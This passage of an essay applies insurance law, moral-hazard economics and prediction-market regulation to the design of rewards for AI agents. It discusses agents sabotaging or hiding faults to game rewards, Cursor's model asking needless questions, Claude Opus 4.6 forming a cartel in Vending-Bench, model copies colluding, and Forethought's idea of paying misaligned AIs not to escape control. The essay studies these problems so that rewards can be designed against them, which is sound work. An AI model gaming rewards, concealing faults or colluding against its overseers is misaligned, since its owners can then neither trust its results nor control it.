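Under American law, people may insure their own lives and later sell the policy, but a stranger may not arrange the purchase from the start. Delaware's Supreme Court explained this distinction in 2011, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Delaware Court Weighs in on Life Settlement Cases* (2011). Buyers may take out a policy intending to resell it, as long as they have an insurable interest at the time and have not already agreed to transfer it. Otherwise the policy is stranger-originated life insurance, which the court called an illegal wager.

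Investors have used elaborate arrangements to appear to be on the right side of this line. In 2005 an insurance broker offered Irene Sloat, a wealthy Florida woman who wanted no more life insurance, the chance to make money from a $10 million policy on her own life. The premiums were $791,520 a year, more than twice her stated income. A trust applied for the policy and named her daughter as its beneficiary, but mother and daughter both signed papers that gave control to Coventry, a company that found such policies for investors. A bank lent the money for the premiums, on terms that let Sloat clear the debt by giving up the policy. After the two years in which insurers can normally contest a policy, Coventry bought it and sold it to the insurance group AIG, as the companies had planned from the start.

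Sloat died in 2022. In *Ameritas Life Insurance Corp. v. U.S. Bank, National Association*, Judge Hall (2026) ruled that the policy had been void from the beginning and let the insurer keep both the $10 million and the premiums. The loss fell on an investment fund that had bought the policy in 2017 at a price that allowed for the risk of such a ruling.

Courts do not always look beyond the paperwork, and they disagree on how far they should. In July 2026 South Dakota's Supreme Court let an investor keep a $10 million payout because the policy had met the state's requirements at the start, according to a bulletin from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *South Dakota Supreme Court Upholds Life Settlement Investor’s Right to Retain* (2026). Georgia's highest court considers all the circumstances, not only who paid the premiums or signed the forms, according to Bongat's *Georgia Supreme Court creates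 new framework for detecting STOLI schemes*. The trade is worth billions of dollars, and Bloomberg Law's *Death Bets Like Apollo’s Put Novel Issues Before Delaware Court* (2025) describes a wave of families suing later investors for the payouts.

Anyone who writes a similar rule for AI agents should expect the same evasion. Suppose the factory lets a firm run its repair agent only if the firm owns a share in the factory's output, so that breakdowns cost the firm money. The firm could buy the share, win the contract and sell the share a week later. It could also keep the share and insure it, or own another company that sells replacement pumps. Checking only that the firm owns the share on the day of signing would miss all of this, so the rule has to cover the firm's whole financial position for as long as the reward lasts.

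### Paying no more than the loss

An owner with an insurable interest can still profit from a loss if the policy pays too much. Suppose the owner insures a $300,000 house for $600,000. If a fire destroys the house, the owner loses $300,000 and receives $600,000, so W is +$300,000.

Insurers deal with this through the principle of indemnity, which limits the payment to the loss. The U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Oregon applied it to fire insurance in *Spare v. Home Mut. Ins. Co.* (1883), and treated a policy whose holder could lose nothing as a mere wager. If the owner insures the $300,000 house for its full value, W falls to zero. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears, makes W negative. With a $10,000 deductible, an owner who burns the house down receives $290,000 and so loses $10,000.

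W depends on the current value of the house, so it can change even if the contract does not. If the house would now sell for only $250,000 and the policy still pays $290,000, W is +$40,000 and the owner again has a motive for arson.

A life has no market price, and by Holmes's time the courts had stopped treating life insurance as indemnity only. For children, lawmakers set fixed limits. Victorian reformers feared that burial clubs, which paid out when a member's child died, gave poor parents a reason to neglect their children. The Friendly Societies Act of 1875 therefore capped the total payout from all such societies at £6 for a child under five and £10 for a child under ten. British law still does not presume that parents have an insurable interest in a child's life. New York allows the insurance but limits the payout to a fixed sum or a fraction of the buying parent's own cover, whichever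 is larger.

Indemnity is awkward as a rule for rewards, because a reward is meant to leave the agent better off. The repairer's operator in the factory makes a profit of $500 per pump after parts and labour. Paying only for parts and labour would reduce W to zero, but the operator would then have no reason to do the job well and little reason to keep the cost down. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) describes the parallel in medicine, where patients spend more on treatment when their insurance covers a larger share of the cost.

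### Leaving part of the loss with the customer

A contract that gives nobody a reason to burn a house down may still give the owner very little reason to look after it. Suppose that better wiring costs $500 a year and cuts the annual chance of a fire that destroys the house from 1% to 0.7%. An uninsured owner saves 0.003 × $300,000 = $900 a year on average and installs it. An owner with full cover saves nothing, and one with the $10,000 deductible saves only $30 a year on average. The deductible would have to exceed about $167,000, over half the value of the house, to make the wiring worth buying, which is much more than is needed to deter arson.

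Insurers can close some of the gap by writing precautions into the policy, such as the number of fire extinguishers or the frequency of inspections. But as Parra and Winter point out, a policy cannot specify how closely a driver watches the road. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) treats the two situations separately. If an insurer can observe how much care a customer takes, it can make the price depend on that care. Otherwise, it has to leave some of the loss with the customer, which defeats part of the purpose of buying insurance.

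Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that when care is hidden and reduces the chance of an accident, the best insurance policy includes a deductible. According to Parra and Winter's survey, a plain deductible is best if care makes accidents rarer but no less severe. If care only makes accidents less severe, the best contract covers small losses in full and large ones in part. For an AI agent whose carelessness causes more faults, this suggests a fixed charge per fault. If its carelessness makes a fault spread, its operator should bear a share of the largest losses.

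Holmstrom's numerical example is a machine repairman, whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks. An owner who could see the effort would pay a flat wage of 0.25, and the machine would run for an average of 1 unit of time. An owner who sees only the running time, x, does best to pay (0.25 + 0.5x)². The repairman then gets 0.0625 if the machine fails at once, 0.25 if it lasts half a unit and 0.5625 if it lasts a whole one. The contract pays for running time, not repairs, so a breakdown always costs the repairman money. However, the machine runs for an average of only half a unit under this contract, because the owner cannot see the effort.

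The effect of cover on behaviour is easiest to measure in health insurance. In an American experiment that began in 1974, the RAND Corporation randomly assigned families to different health plans. *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care* (Manning, Newhouse and colleagues, 1987) found that medical spending was about 45% higher for people with free care than for people who had to pay 95% of their bills up to a yearly limit. That is a large effect, but it concerns spending after people fall ill. It is weak evidence about whether cover makes them careless about falling ill, and even weaker evidence about how often anyone causes a loss on purpose.

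Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, found that American doctors had almost complete insurance against malpractice claims, although the theory predicts that they should pay part of each claim. Danzon argues that courts make mistakes about negligence, so even careful doctors want insurance. If doctors paid part of the award, insurers would also have less reason to pay for a good defence. A designer who splits a loss between two parties may likewise find that each now does less to prevent it.

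### A repairer that pays for faults

A charge on an agent can work like an insurance deductible. Suppose an agent that repairs pumps earns 1 for every fault it fixes and pays 1.2 for every fault that arises. If it creates a fault and then fixes it, it loses 0.2. It still has a reason to fix faults already on record, since fixing one reduces its loss from 1.2 to 0.2. Some pumps will break however good the agent is. With ten natural faults a month, the agent would lose 2 even if it fixed them all, so the owner also has to pay it a flat monthly fee. The fee does not change these incentives because the agent gets it either way.

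However, the agent now gains by hiding faults. It loses 0.2 for a fault that it reports and fixes, but nothing for a fault that nobody records. Under the old contract, it had an incentive to report faults, and even to invent them. When Cursor's coding model could lose points for bad edits but not for edits it never made, it similarly began asking needless questions.

Changing the size of the charge trades one temptation for the other. Let k be the charge per recorded fault, s the agent's cost of secretly creating a fault and h its cost of hiding one, both including the expected penalty if someone finds out. Creating and fixing a fault pays if 1 − k > s. Hiding an existing fault, compared with reporting and fixing it, pays if k − 1 > h. The agent is honest in both respects only when

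**1 − s < k < 1 + h**

If sabotage and concealment both cost the agent almost nothing, as they might for software that writes its own logs, the charge would have to be very close to 1. At a charge of 1.2, hiding a fault must cost the agent more than 0.2 to be unprofitable. If inspectors find one in ten hidden faults, a penalty of more than 2 for each one they find is enough.

The owner could instead charge for lost output, which is harder to conceal. In the earlier example, a breakdown that stops the production line costs the factory $50,000. If the repairer's operator bears 1% of that loss, it pays $500, which cancels the repair fee, and any larger share makes a breakdown a net loss for the operator. Hiding a worn bearing then gains the operator little if the bearing will stop the line next week anyway. This is an opposing stake, the closest equivalent of an insurable interest. As usual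 when an agent bears risk, the operator will want a higher fee, because it also loses money when production stops for lack of raw materials.

### Rewards that level off

When a reward grows with the size of the problem, an agent may gain by waiting. The Diff's *Death Markets*, a newsletter article about bets on people's deaths, makes this point about whistleblowers who receive a share of the fraud they expose. If they are confident that nobody else knows about the fraud, they earn more by letting it grow before they report it. The investment bank Bear Stearns set up a reward scheme for its own whistleblowers, and its head soon capped the rewards. An AI agent that earns more for finding worse security flaws would also have a reason to leave a small flaw open until it became a large one.

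A cap removes the gain from any work beyond it, including honest work. A compromise is to reduce the payment after a certain point without cutting it to zero. Suppose the factory pays $500 for each of the first ten repairs in a month and $100 for each one after that. With the figures used earlier, sabotage costs $170 and brings in $300 at the full rate, so it is worthwhile. At the lower rate it brings in only $60, so it is not, but a real repair still earns $100. If the factory normally has fifteen breakdowns a month, an extra one will nearly always be paid at the lower rate. In a month with fewer than ten breakdowns, the operator would again have a reason to create a few.

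Economists call such a reward concave, because each further unit of success adds less than the one before. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes giving AIs preferences of the same shape, by training them to value extra money or computing power less the more they have. Such an AI would choose a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The proposal is mainly meant for an AI with goals its developers did not intend, which might try to escape human control. Someone would pay the AI to cooperate, and it would lose the payments if it rebelled and failed.

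Forethought's running example is the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. The AI's utility never exceeds 1, however rich it becomes. Suppose it thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it vast wealth and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The rebellion then has an expected utility of 0.5. If the AI thinks people are 51% likely to keep a promise to pay, an offer of about $394 is worth slightly more to it than rebelling. Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, that comes to roughly 10 cents a day. An AI that valued money in proportion to its amount would want more than half the universe, even if it were certain of being paid.

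The result depends on the AI thinking that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might not think so. It also warns against too much risk aversion, because a very cautious AI would prefer a small theft that is almost certain to succeed. The AI in the example would choose a 51% chance of earning $394 over a 99% chance of stealing $10, but by the same formula, an AI eight times as risk-averse would steal.

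In this factory, then, risk aversion can help or hurt. An operator that cares only about average profit gains an average of $130 per sabotaged pump, despite a 10% chance of losing $1,500. An AI with the preferences in Forethought's example would refuse to sabotage the pumps if the money were its own, because to it the possible loss far outweighs any possible gain. But where nobody inspects the pumps, sabotage brings a small and fairly safe gain, which risk aversion does nothing to discourage.

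Forethought suggests ways to train such preferences and gives reasons the training might work, but does not present an AI that has them. The experiments in which language models barely responded to offers of a reward are another reason for doubt, because wages can deter an AI only if it cares about them.

### Whose loss counts

In insurance law, the relevant person is the one who would collect. For an AI agent today, that is the operator, because the model owns nothing. Charges and opposing stakes therefore have to fall on the operator and on any company that shares its profits. The 1774 Act requires a policy to name whoever benefits from it. The same rule would be useful here, since a factory can hardly judge its contractor's interests without knowing who stands to benefit.

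The operator's losses affect the agent only if the operator builds them into its instructions or its training. Suppose the factory pays 1 per repair and charges 1.2 per fault, but the operator trains its agent on completed repairs alone. The agent keeps creating faults, and the operator loses 0.2 on each one until someone finds the cause. The operator now has a reason to investigate, which it lacked when every fault was profitable. To stop the behaviour directly, the operator would have to change the training signal so that it subtracts points for new faults.

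Holmstrom's model has to assume that a contract cannot take more from an agent than the agent owns. A small operator, for example, cannot pay for a $50,000 stoppage, whatever it has signed. Points have an advantage over money here, because a developer can subtract as many as it likes. But it can subtract them only for faults that the training process can detect, and larger penalties also give the agent more incentive to hide faults.

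Insurers also encourage customers to be careful by charging them more after a claim. Parra and Winter explain that, in the standard theory, this works only because customers differ in ways the insurer cannot see. A driver who avoids accidents this year looks safer to the insurer and pays less next year, so the driver has a reason to be careful now. An operator that wants to keep its contracts may likewise be careful to protect its record. That record is less informative if the operator replaces the model every few months, because last year's faults may be poor evidence of how this year's version will perform.

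If AIs received wages, someone would have to decide which AI to pay. Thousands of copies of one model may be working at once, and each might care about payments to the others or only about its own. Forethought recommends paying every copy, which is safe in either case and costs little at 10 cents a day.

### Whether insurance reduces harm or adds to it

An operator that must bear losses will probably try to insure against them, which could undo the designer's work. If an insurer pays the $1,500 that the operator loses when someone discovers sabotage, F in the inequality falls to the policy's deductible. Policies usually exclude deliberate damage, but the operator of an AI agent can often truthfully say that it never intended any.

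Scholars disagree about whether insurance makes such harm more or less common overall. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out both sides. Supporters point to insurers that have enforced safety codes, audited their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Critics have found insurers that underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how often and under what conditions.

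Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a commercial interest in the question, thinks insurance helps most where firms were too careless to begin with. One reason for carelessness is that a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm with $10 million has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. Halving that chance saves it only $5,000 a year on average, because it would go bankrupt and leave most of the damage unpaid. If it had to insure the full $1 billion at a fair price, the premium would be $1 million a year, and halving the risk would save it $500,000 a year.

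The example works only if the insurer can tell that the risk has halved and lowers the premium to match. Insurers have long records of claims for houses and cars but very few for a new kind of AI agent, and a severe accident may never have happened. The firm also has no reason to buy $1 billion of cover unless it is required to, because bankruptcy already protects it from most of the loss at no charge.

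Trout therefore does not expect the market alone to produce this benefit for the leading AI developers, and proposes a law requiring them to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. That insurer would have a reason to inspect each member, since all the members would pay for one member's accident. The law would forbid a developer to meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would then be paying premiums to itself.

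## Refusing rewards on outcomes that one actor can decide

A single-actor outcome is one that a person or system can decide alone, such as one pitch in a baseball game or one word in a speech. If deciding it also takes almost no effort or money and looks like ordinary conduct, then Δp in the inequality is close to 1, c and q are close to zero, and even a small W makes it worth causing the event. The designer can then refuse to offer the reward, or offer it and punish anyone who abuses it.

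Lawyers have argued about this choice for event contracts. Macey and Enriques distinguish contract regulation, which refuses to recognise or list an agreement because of what it will predictably tempt people to do, from conduct regulation, which allows the agreement and punishes fraud or manipulation afterwards. Stock markets need conduct regulation, because abolishing share trading to stop insider dealing would also stop companies from raising money. A market on a referee's next call is much easier to do without. A ban also spares the authorities from proving why somebody acted as they did. But it takes the contract away from honest users too, and someone has to judge in advance which contracts people would abuse.

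### What American exchanges may list

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, has powers of both kinds, described in its June proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The law requires a new contract to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The exchange decides for itself whether the contract meets this standard and certifies to the agency that it complies. Checking every contract beforehand would be a very large job. Registered exchanges listed about 220 event contracts in all of 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone, according to Macey and Enriques. Once a contract is trading, the agency's Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud and manipulation.

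Congress also gave the CFTC power to bar some contracts that pass the exchange's own check. The agency can do so if a contract involves war, terrorism, assassination, gaming, activity illegal under federal or state law, or something similar, and the agency finds the contract contrary to the public interest.

In March 2026 the agency's staff issued advisory 26-08 on event contracts and requested public comment on which kinds to prohibit (Aron and O'Leary, *CFTC Seeks Input on Prediction Markets as Staff Signal Heightened Scrutiny*, 2026). The advisory created no new rules, according to Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026). Staff reminded exchanges that they must monitor trading in real time, and encouraged them to follow the integrity standards of the sports they list. Staff thought that contracts on the combined performance of several participants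 over a season were generally harder to manipulate. They were more worried about contracts that depend on injuries, fights or "the action of a single individual or a small group of individuals", such as referees, as quoted by the website InGame. Registered exchanges offered no contracts on those actions at the time.

Under the more specific June proposal, the CFTC would weigh whether a contract's price provides useful information, whether the contract carries a particular risk of manipulation, and whether the exchange can police it. In sport, the agency would probably accept contracts on final scores, winners and statistics for a whole game or season. It would probably bar contracts on a player's injury, a referee's decision, a fight, or a discrete action such as the outcome of a single pitch. One player or coach can decide a discrete action, and outsiders know too little about it for the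 price to be very informative. The agency took comments until 27 July.

The agency gives two reasons for trusting the broader outcomes. A participant usually can't decide them alone, and anyone who tried would play in a way that looked unusual compared with their earlier games. The agency applies the second reason even to tennis and golf. But as Macey and Enriques point out, a tennis player can lose a singles match on purpose. The player needs no help to do this, even though a match consists of hundreds of actions, so only the chance that someone notices protects the contract.

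The CFTC considers nearly any contract on war, terrorism or assassination likely to be against the public interest. A payout could encourage the violence. The price would also be a poor forecast, because the people who know most have a duty to keep quiet. And someone planning an attack could buy "no" contracts to make it look unlikely and draw the authorities' attention elsewhere. The CFTC treats contracts on crime similarly, with an exception for crime rates across a general area over a long period. Insurers could use such a figure, and a single burglary barely changes it.

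This power does not clearly cover a contract on which words a company's chief executive will use when presenting its results, because the presentation is not a game and breaks no law. The main safeguard before trading starts is therefore the general duty to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate. The first to decide whether the contract meets that standard is the exchange that hopes to earn fees from it.

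### The pitches of Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz

American bookmakers take bets on single baseball pitches, such as whether one will miss the strike zone or how fast it will be. In November 2025 federal prosecutors accused two pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, of rigging pitches so that people they knew could win such bets. According to the indictment, as described in CAFE's *Polymarket's Insider Trading Problem*, the bettors learned in advance what was coming and won thousands of dollars, and the pitchers received bribes or kickbacks in return.

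A single pitch suits this kind of fraud well. If a pitch ordinarily has, say, a 40% chance of missing the strike zone, a pitcher who means to miss can raise that to nearly 100%, so Δp is about 0.6. Missing usually does the team little harm, because a batter needs four such pitches to walk. The pitch also looks normal. Prosecutors alleged that Clase had rigged 18 pitches, going back to 2023. Defector's *Emmanuel Clase And Luis Ortiz's Guilty Verdict Doesn't Solve Anything* (2026) reports that Bo Naylor, who caught seven of them, testified that he had noticed nothing unusual and that most fitted the scouting report.

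The investigation began after a betting-integrity firm flagged two pitches that Ortiz threw in 2025. A month-long trial began in Brooklyn in November 2026. On 7 December the jury convicted Clase of all four conspiracy charges that Defector lists: wire fraud, honest-services wire fraud (which concerns betraying an employer's trust), influencing sporting contests by bribery, and money laundering. It convicted Ortiz of the money-laundering conspiracy but acquitted him of three other conspiracy charges, as Neumeister (2026) reports in *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy*.

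Existing law was enough to convict Clase, as supporters of punishment can point out, but the verdict came about three years after the earliest suspect pitches. The man whose pitches started the inquiry was cleared of fraud and bribery. Defector also complains that most of the charges concerned cheating the bookmakers, and that a conviction does little for spectators who now wonder whether any given pitch is rigged.

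Major League Baseball responded by agreeing with its betting partners to cap bets on single pitches at $200 and exclude them from parlays, which are combined bets that pay only if every part wins. The parlay ban may matter as much as the cap. At even odds, five separate $200 bets on rigged pitches would win $1,000, whereas a single $200 parlay on all five would win $6,200. A group can still get around the cap, since twenty friends betting $200 each could win $4,000 on one pitch. But each friend is another person who might talk, so the cap reduces W and probably raises q.

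The league thus chose a smaller reward over a ban. Under the June proposal, a regulated exchange probably could not list bets of any size on the same pitch.

### Keeping participants away from the bets

Major League Baseball forbids its players to bet on baseball, and other large leagues have similar rules. These rules aim to reduce W to zero for the people who can most easily decide the outcome, while letting everyone else bet. Financial exchanges have copied this approach. The CFTC would look favourably on an exchange that kept out traders who probably have inside information. Todd Haugh, John Holden and Matthew Turk, who teach business law at Indiana University, point out in *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that an exchange can also use its terms of service to exclude people whom the law would allow to trade.

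People can get around such a rule quite easily by having someone else bet for them. In the baseball case, other people placed the bets and paid the pitchers a share that no bookmaker would see. If a friend wins $10,000 and hands over $3,000, the ban has cut the player's W from $10,000 to $3,000, which could still be more than enough to persuade him to throw one bad pitch. But the ban also forces the player to rely on an accomplice and leaves a payment for investigators to find. Ortiz's one conviction was for a conspiracy involving money. Officials can have a stake as well as players. The CFTC's proposal cites Tim Donaghy, a basketball official who pleaded guilty over a betting scheme that used his inside information.

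Any rule that bars an AI agent's operator from holding a stake could be avoided by having the operator's staff, its owners or another firm under its control hold the stake instead. Macey and Enriques allow for this in their definition of a dangerous contract, which covers events that a trader can influence directly or through other people.

The stake also doesn't have to come from the agent's employer. A power company might avoid paying its grid-control agent for anything to do with blackouts, but if an exchange lists a contract on whether the region will have a blackout, the agent's operator can still buy that contract.

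### From spoken words to assassinations

People have also bet on which words the head of a company would use in a call with investors. On one such call, the chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange read out the entire list of words that people had bet on. He did this openly, without an accomplice and without breaking any equipment. Macey and Enriques use the episode to show how completely one person can control a contract's outcome. People who had bet against those words lost money, but hardly anyone else was harmed.

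The Policy Analysis Market is at the other extreme. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it to forecast events in the Middle East. Its planned subjects included coups, assassinations and the stability of governments, and one example shown to Congress was a biological attack on Israel. The government dropped the project within days of the first press reports in July 2003. Senator Tom Daschle said it could give people a reason to commit terrorism. The economist Joseph Stiglitz made the same objection in terms of moral hazard, since a terrorist could buy "yes" on an attack and then carry it out. A terrorist could also trade to mislead the officials watching the price.

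Biological attacks are hardly single-actor outcomes in the way that words are. Most people who might bet on one could do nothing to bring it about, so Δp would be tiny for nearly every trader. The contract is still unacceptable because of the harm that would result if even one trader acted on it. The amount of harm therefore has to be judged separately from how easily someone can cause the event.

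Macey and Enriques would ban the contract on a biological attack but see no problem with one on a change of regime in Iran. Describing an outcome more broadly, however, does not remove the harmful ways of reaching it. A change of regime can happen through an election, a revolt or a murder, and the contract would pay out for any of them. Macey and Enriques themselves note that settling a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would leave office as Supreme Leader proved extremely problematic.

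### Exclusion or enforcement

Macey and Enriques call a contract corruption-prone if a trader can materially influence the event that decides the payment. They would presume that exchanges should not list contracts on a person's own acts, referees' discretion, statements or decisions that one individual controls, results whose settlement source is compromised, or gravely harmful events with little forecasting value. An exchange could overcome the presumption by showing that other safeguards, such as independent verification, limits on bet size or a ban on bets by participants, remove the trader's influence. It could also argue that the stakes are trivial or that people need the contract to offset losses they would otherwise suffer. Macey and Enriques are much less worried about contracts on the winner of a reality show or a beauty pageant, because although a few people could rig the result,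 others would probably notice.

Haugh, Holden and Turk would instead prohibit the conduct and enforce the prohibition aggressively. They argue that the law already covers a trader who takes a position and then rigs the event, or who trades on stolen secrets. They are mostly concerned with people who know a great deal and have done nothing wrong. Their favourite example is a 21-year-old who stood outside the stadium before the 2026 Super Bowl, timed rehearsals of the national anthem with a stopwatch, and reportedly made more than $50,000 by betting on how long it would last. They think such a market should reward exactly this sort of research.

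Both sides want to leave well-informed traders alone, but they disagree about the anthem contract because the singer can add two seconds to the last note. Under Macey and Enriques' rule, an exchange should presumably not list it unless the sums are too small to matter. The rival proposal would allow the contract, and the authorities would have to prove that a singer who held a note too long did so for money. Macey and Enriques seem to be right about this example, because that would be very difficult to prove and a forecast of the anthem's length is of almost no use to anyone who has not bet on it.

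They also argue that laws on inside information are a poor fit for people who control events. An employee who trades on the company's unpublished figures misuses information that belongs to the company, whereas a referee who trades on his own upcoming decision has taken nobody's secret. This is right, but it does not refute Haugh and his co-authors, who would rely on the law against manipulation in such cases. The two proposals mainly disagree about how often the authorities can prove manipulation, and the mixed verdict in the baseball case partly supports each side.

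The choice is harder for a contract that people need. The CFTC mentions tariffs as a risk that businesses cannot properly hedge in other markets. Suppose an importer would pay an extra $2 million if a certain tariff took effect. It buys two million contracts at 20 cents each, and each pays $1 if the tariff takes effect. The importer then loses the $400,000 it paid for the contracts whether or not the tariff takes effect, so it has nothing to gain from the tariff. A friend of the official who decides on the tariff could buy the same contracts. The friend imports nothing, so they would be $2 million better off with the tariff than without it.

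Macey and Enriques would presume against this contract if one official controls the decision, unless its value as a hedge outweighs the risk. They would allow contracts on American interest rates because of their value as hedges, but a well-insulated body of twelve makes that decision. For the tariff, their rule only requires someone to weigh the hedge against the risk. Relying on enforcement would let the importer hedge, but corruption would be hard to prove because an official can nearly always find a respectable reason for a tariff.

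It may be better to let each buyer hold only as many contracts as its own exposure justifies, as in insurance. The importer could then buy cover, but the official's friend could not. But sellers gain if the tariff does not happen, so the exchange would have to stop the official's friends from selling too. Excluding everyone without an exposure would also remove many of the informed traders who make the price a useful forecast.

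A hedging exception may not matter much in practice. Macey and Enriques accept that hardly anyone now uses prediction markets to hedge, because too few people trade on them. The CFTC takes a looser view and counts a contract as useful if its price might help somebody make a business decision. It suggests, for example, that contracts on how many points a basketball player will score could help to forecast audience demand. Almost any contract is useful by that standard, so asking what benefits a ban would remove no longer excludes many contracts.

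Another drawback of a ban, according to the agency, is that traders may move to foreign markets with less supervision. This is less of a concern for a designer of AI rewards, because if a factory stops rewarding an AI agent for repairing its pumps, no foreign factory will start rewarding the agent for those repairs.

### An admission test for AI rewards

Traders in a prediction market are supposed to forecast events, so a trader who can control the event is a problem. But an AI agent's task is often to bring the event about. A coding agent whose work alone determines whether a program runs correctly is doing what its owner wants, and a rule against rewarding outcomes that one actor can decide would forbid most useful training. Sole control is a reason for suspicion only when the owner would not want the agent to cause the event on purpose.

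With that caveat, the legal debate suggests four questions to ask before offering an outcome reward. Can the agent decide the outcome alone? How much harm would the agent do by causing it? What would the designer lose by not rewarding it? Could the designer reward a broader outcome instead?

The repairer in the factory can break a pump without help, and a breakdown that stops the production line costs $50,000. If the fee per repair makes the repairer faster, and the extra speed is worth $10,000 a month, then a one-in-five chance each month that the repairer stops the line by sabotage cancels the benefit. The owner should therefore refuse the repair fee. The factory could instead pay a flat fee plus an amount for every hour the line runs, so that breakdowns would reduce the repairer's pay.

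The table applies the questions to this and some other rewards.

| Reward | Can the agent decide it alone? | Harm if it does | Lost by refusing | Broader outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for each pump repaired | Yes, by breaking pumps | Production stops | Some speed | Hours the line runs | Refuse and replace |
| Fee for each breakdown correctly forecast | Yes, if it can change the pumps' settings | Production stops | Early warnings | Accuracy across all pumps, including all-clears | Admit only without access to the settings |
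| Points for each customer complaint closed | Yes, by closing it unsolved | Customers give up | Very little | Customers who do not complain again within a month | Refuse and replace |
| Bounty for each security flaw found | Yes, in code it writes itself | A break-in | A search for real flaws | Flaws in code that others wrote | Admit for others' code only |
| Commission on each sale | No, a buyer must agree | Misled buyers | Most of the reason to sell | Sales that buyers do not reverse within 90 days | Admit the broader version |

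The answer to the first question depends partly on what the agent has permission to do, which its designer can restrict. A baseball league has to let the pitcher throw the ball, but a factory can remove the forecaster's access to the pump settings, because the forecaster's job is only to read vibration data. Removing that access makes a dangerous reward much safer without changing its size.

Broader outcomes have a drawback not shown in the table. They reduce the effect of honest work on the reward, as well as the effect of sabotage. The hours a line runs also depend on raw materials, staff and the weather. If good maintenance raises monthly output by 1%, and output varies by about 5% from month to month for other reasons, the owner would need roughly a hundred months of records to see the difference clearly. A contractor will not wait that long to find out whether the work raised output.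 In a simulated factory, a hundred months may take an afternoon to run, so a broad outcome is often more practical as a training signal than as the basis for a fee.

Dilution is also a less important benefit than reversing the incentive to cheat. Someone who bets on a baseball game can back either team, so the broader outcome only makes cheating harder. Paying the repairer for running time, as in Holmstrom's example, also reverses the incentive, because the repairer then gains when the machine keeps running. When a designer can choose among broader outcomes, one that the owner wants for its own sake is better than one that merely depends on many people.

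### When many actors give little protection

Someone who applies the test will usually relax when the first answer is no. For an AI agent, that can be a mistake.

An outcome with many actors is hard to rig because the actors decide separately. Macey and Enriques add that a player who throws a game cannot know whether somebody on the other team is doing the same. Neither point holds if several of the actors are copies of one model trained on the same reward, because copies that all gain from the same result will not cancel one another out. Suppose 101 reviewers vote on whether a product passes a safety check, and each is as likely to vote yes as no. An agent that controls one vote raises the chance of a pass from 50% to about 54%. With 11 votes the chance is about 88%, and with 21 it is about 99%. If a fifth of the reviewers are copies that gain from a pass, the outcome is therefore close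 to a single-actor one.

An agent can also persuade the other actors to cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 did this when it organised its three Vending-Bench rivals into a cartel. A designer who counted the four sellers would have classed the price of water there as a many-actor outcome.

An agent can profit from even a slight influence on outcomes if it uses that influence often. Macey and Enriques observe that a player in a team sport can usually only shift the odds, but that this is enough for someone who gambles a lot. If an agent raises its chance of winning even-money $100 bets from 50% to 52%, it still has about a 31% chance of being behind after 100 bets. After 10,000 independent bets, it is $40,000 ahead on average, and its chance of being behind is less than one in 10,000.

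Training can reinforce behavior that gives an equally slight advantage, as it did with the repairer's half-shut valves. A human contractor might never notice that a trick raises the chance of a bonus by two percentage points, or might not think it worth the trouble, but training could still reinforce it over many thousands of practice runs.

The CFTC's other reason for trusting broad outcomes is that players who cheat play differently than they did before. That reason is also weaker for AI agents. Investigators can compare a pitcher's suspicious game with years of honest ones, but an agent that learned in training to cheat has done so since it was deployed, so its record has no honest period.

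For each outcome, a designer should therefore count the contributing decisions that the agent could not make itself, make through its copies, or persuade someone else to make. The designer should recount whenever the operator adds copies of the agent or gives it a new way to contact people. If few such decisions remain, the designer should treat the reward like one based on a single pitch.

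## Choosing how the outcome is measured

An agent that cannot decide an outcome may still be able to influence the settlement source, which is often easier than changing the event itself. The best-documented recent case involves bets on the price of Bitcoin.

### Two trades on one price

Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a public blockchain, launched a five-minute Bitcoin contract on 12 February 2026. It pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August, each contract settled on a single price at the close, which an outside service called Chainlink calculated from trades on many exchanges.

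*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes how a trader can profit from this with two trades. The trader first buys contracts that pay if Bitcoin's price rises. If the price is slightly below its starting level in the last few seconds, the trader buys enough Bitcoin on a large exchange to push it above that level. The trader probably loses a little on the Bitcoin, because its price soon falls back, but collects $1 on every contract.

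A trader could change the result of a close contract by moving the price of Bitcoin, even though the Bitcoin market is large, because they only have to outweigh the other orders in the final seconds. In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 of the contracts, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance, the largest exchange. But in half of all windows the price moved by less than 0.066% from start to finish, so a small push could be enough. Combining prices from many exchanges gives the settlement price only limited protection, because other traders quickly remove price gaps between exchanges, and a push on Binance therefore tends to spread to the rest.

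### Who pays in the model

Dai and colleagues modeled a single contract whose buyer may be a manipulator. After the contract is bought, a trader places an order in the Bitcoin market, either knowing which way the price should go or trading for unrelated reasons. If the order is to buy, the manipulator does nothing, since the contract is already likely to pay. If it is to sell, the manipulator buys Bitcoin just before the close.

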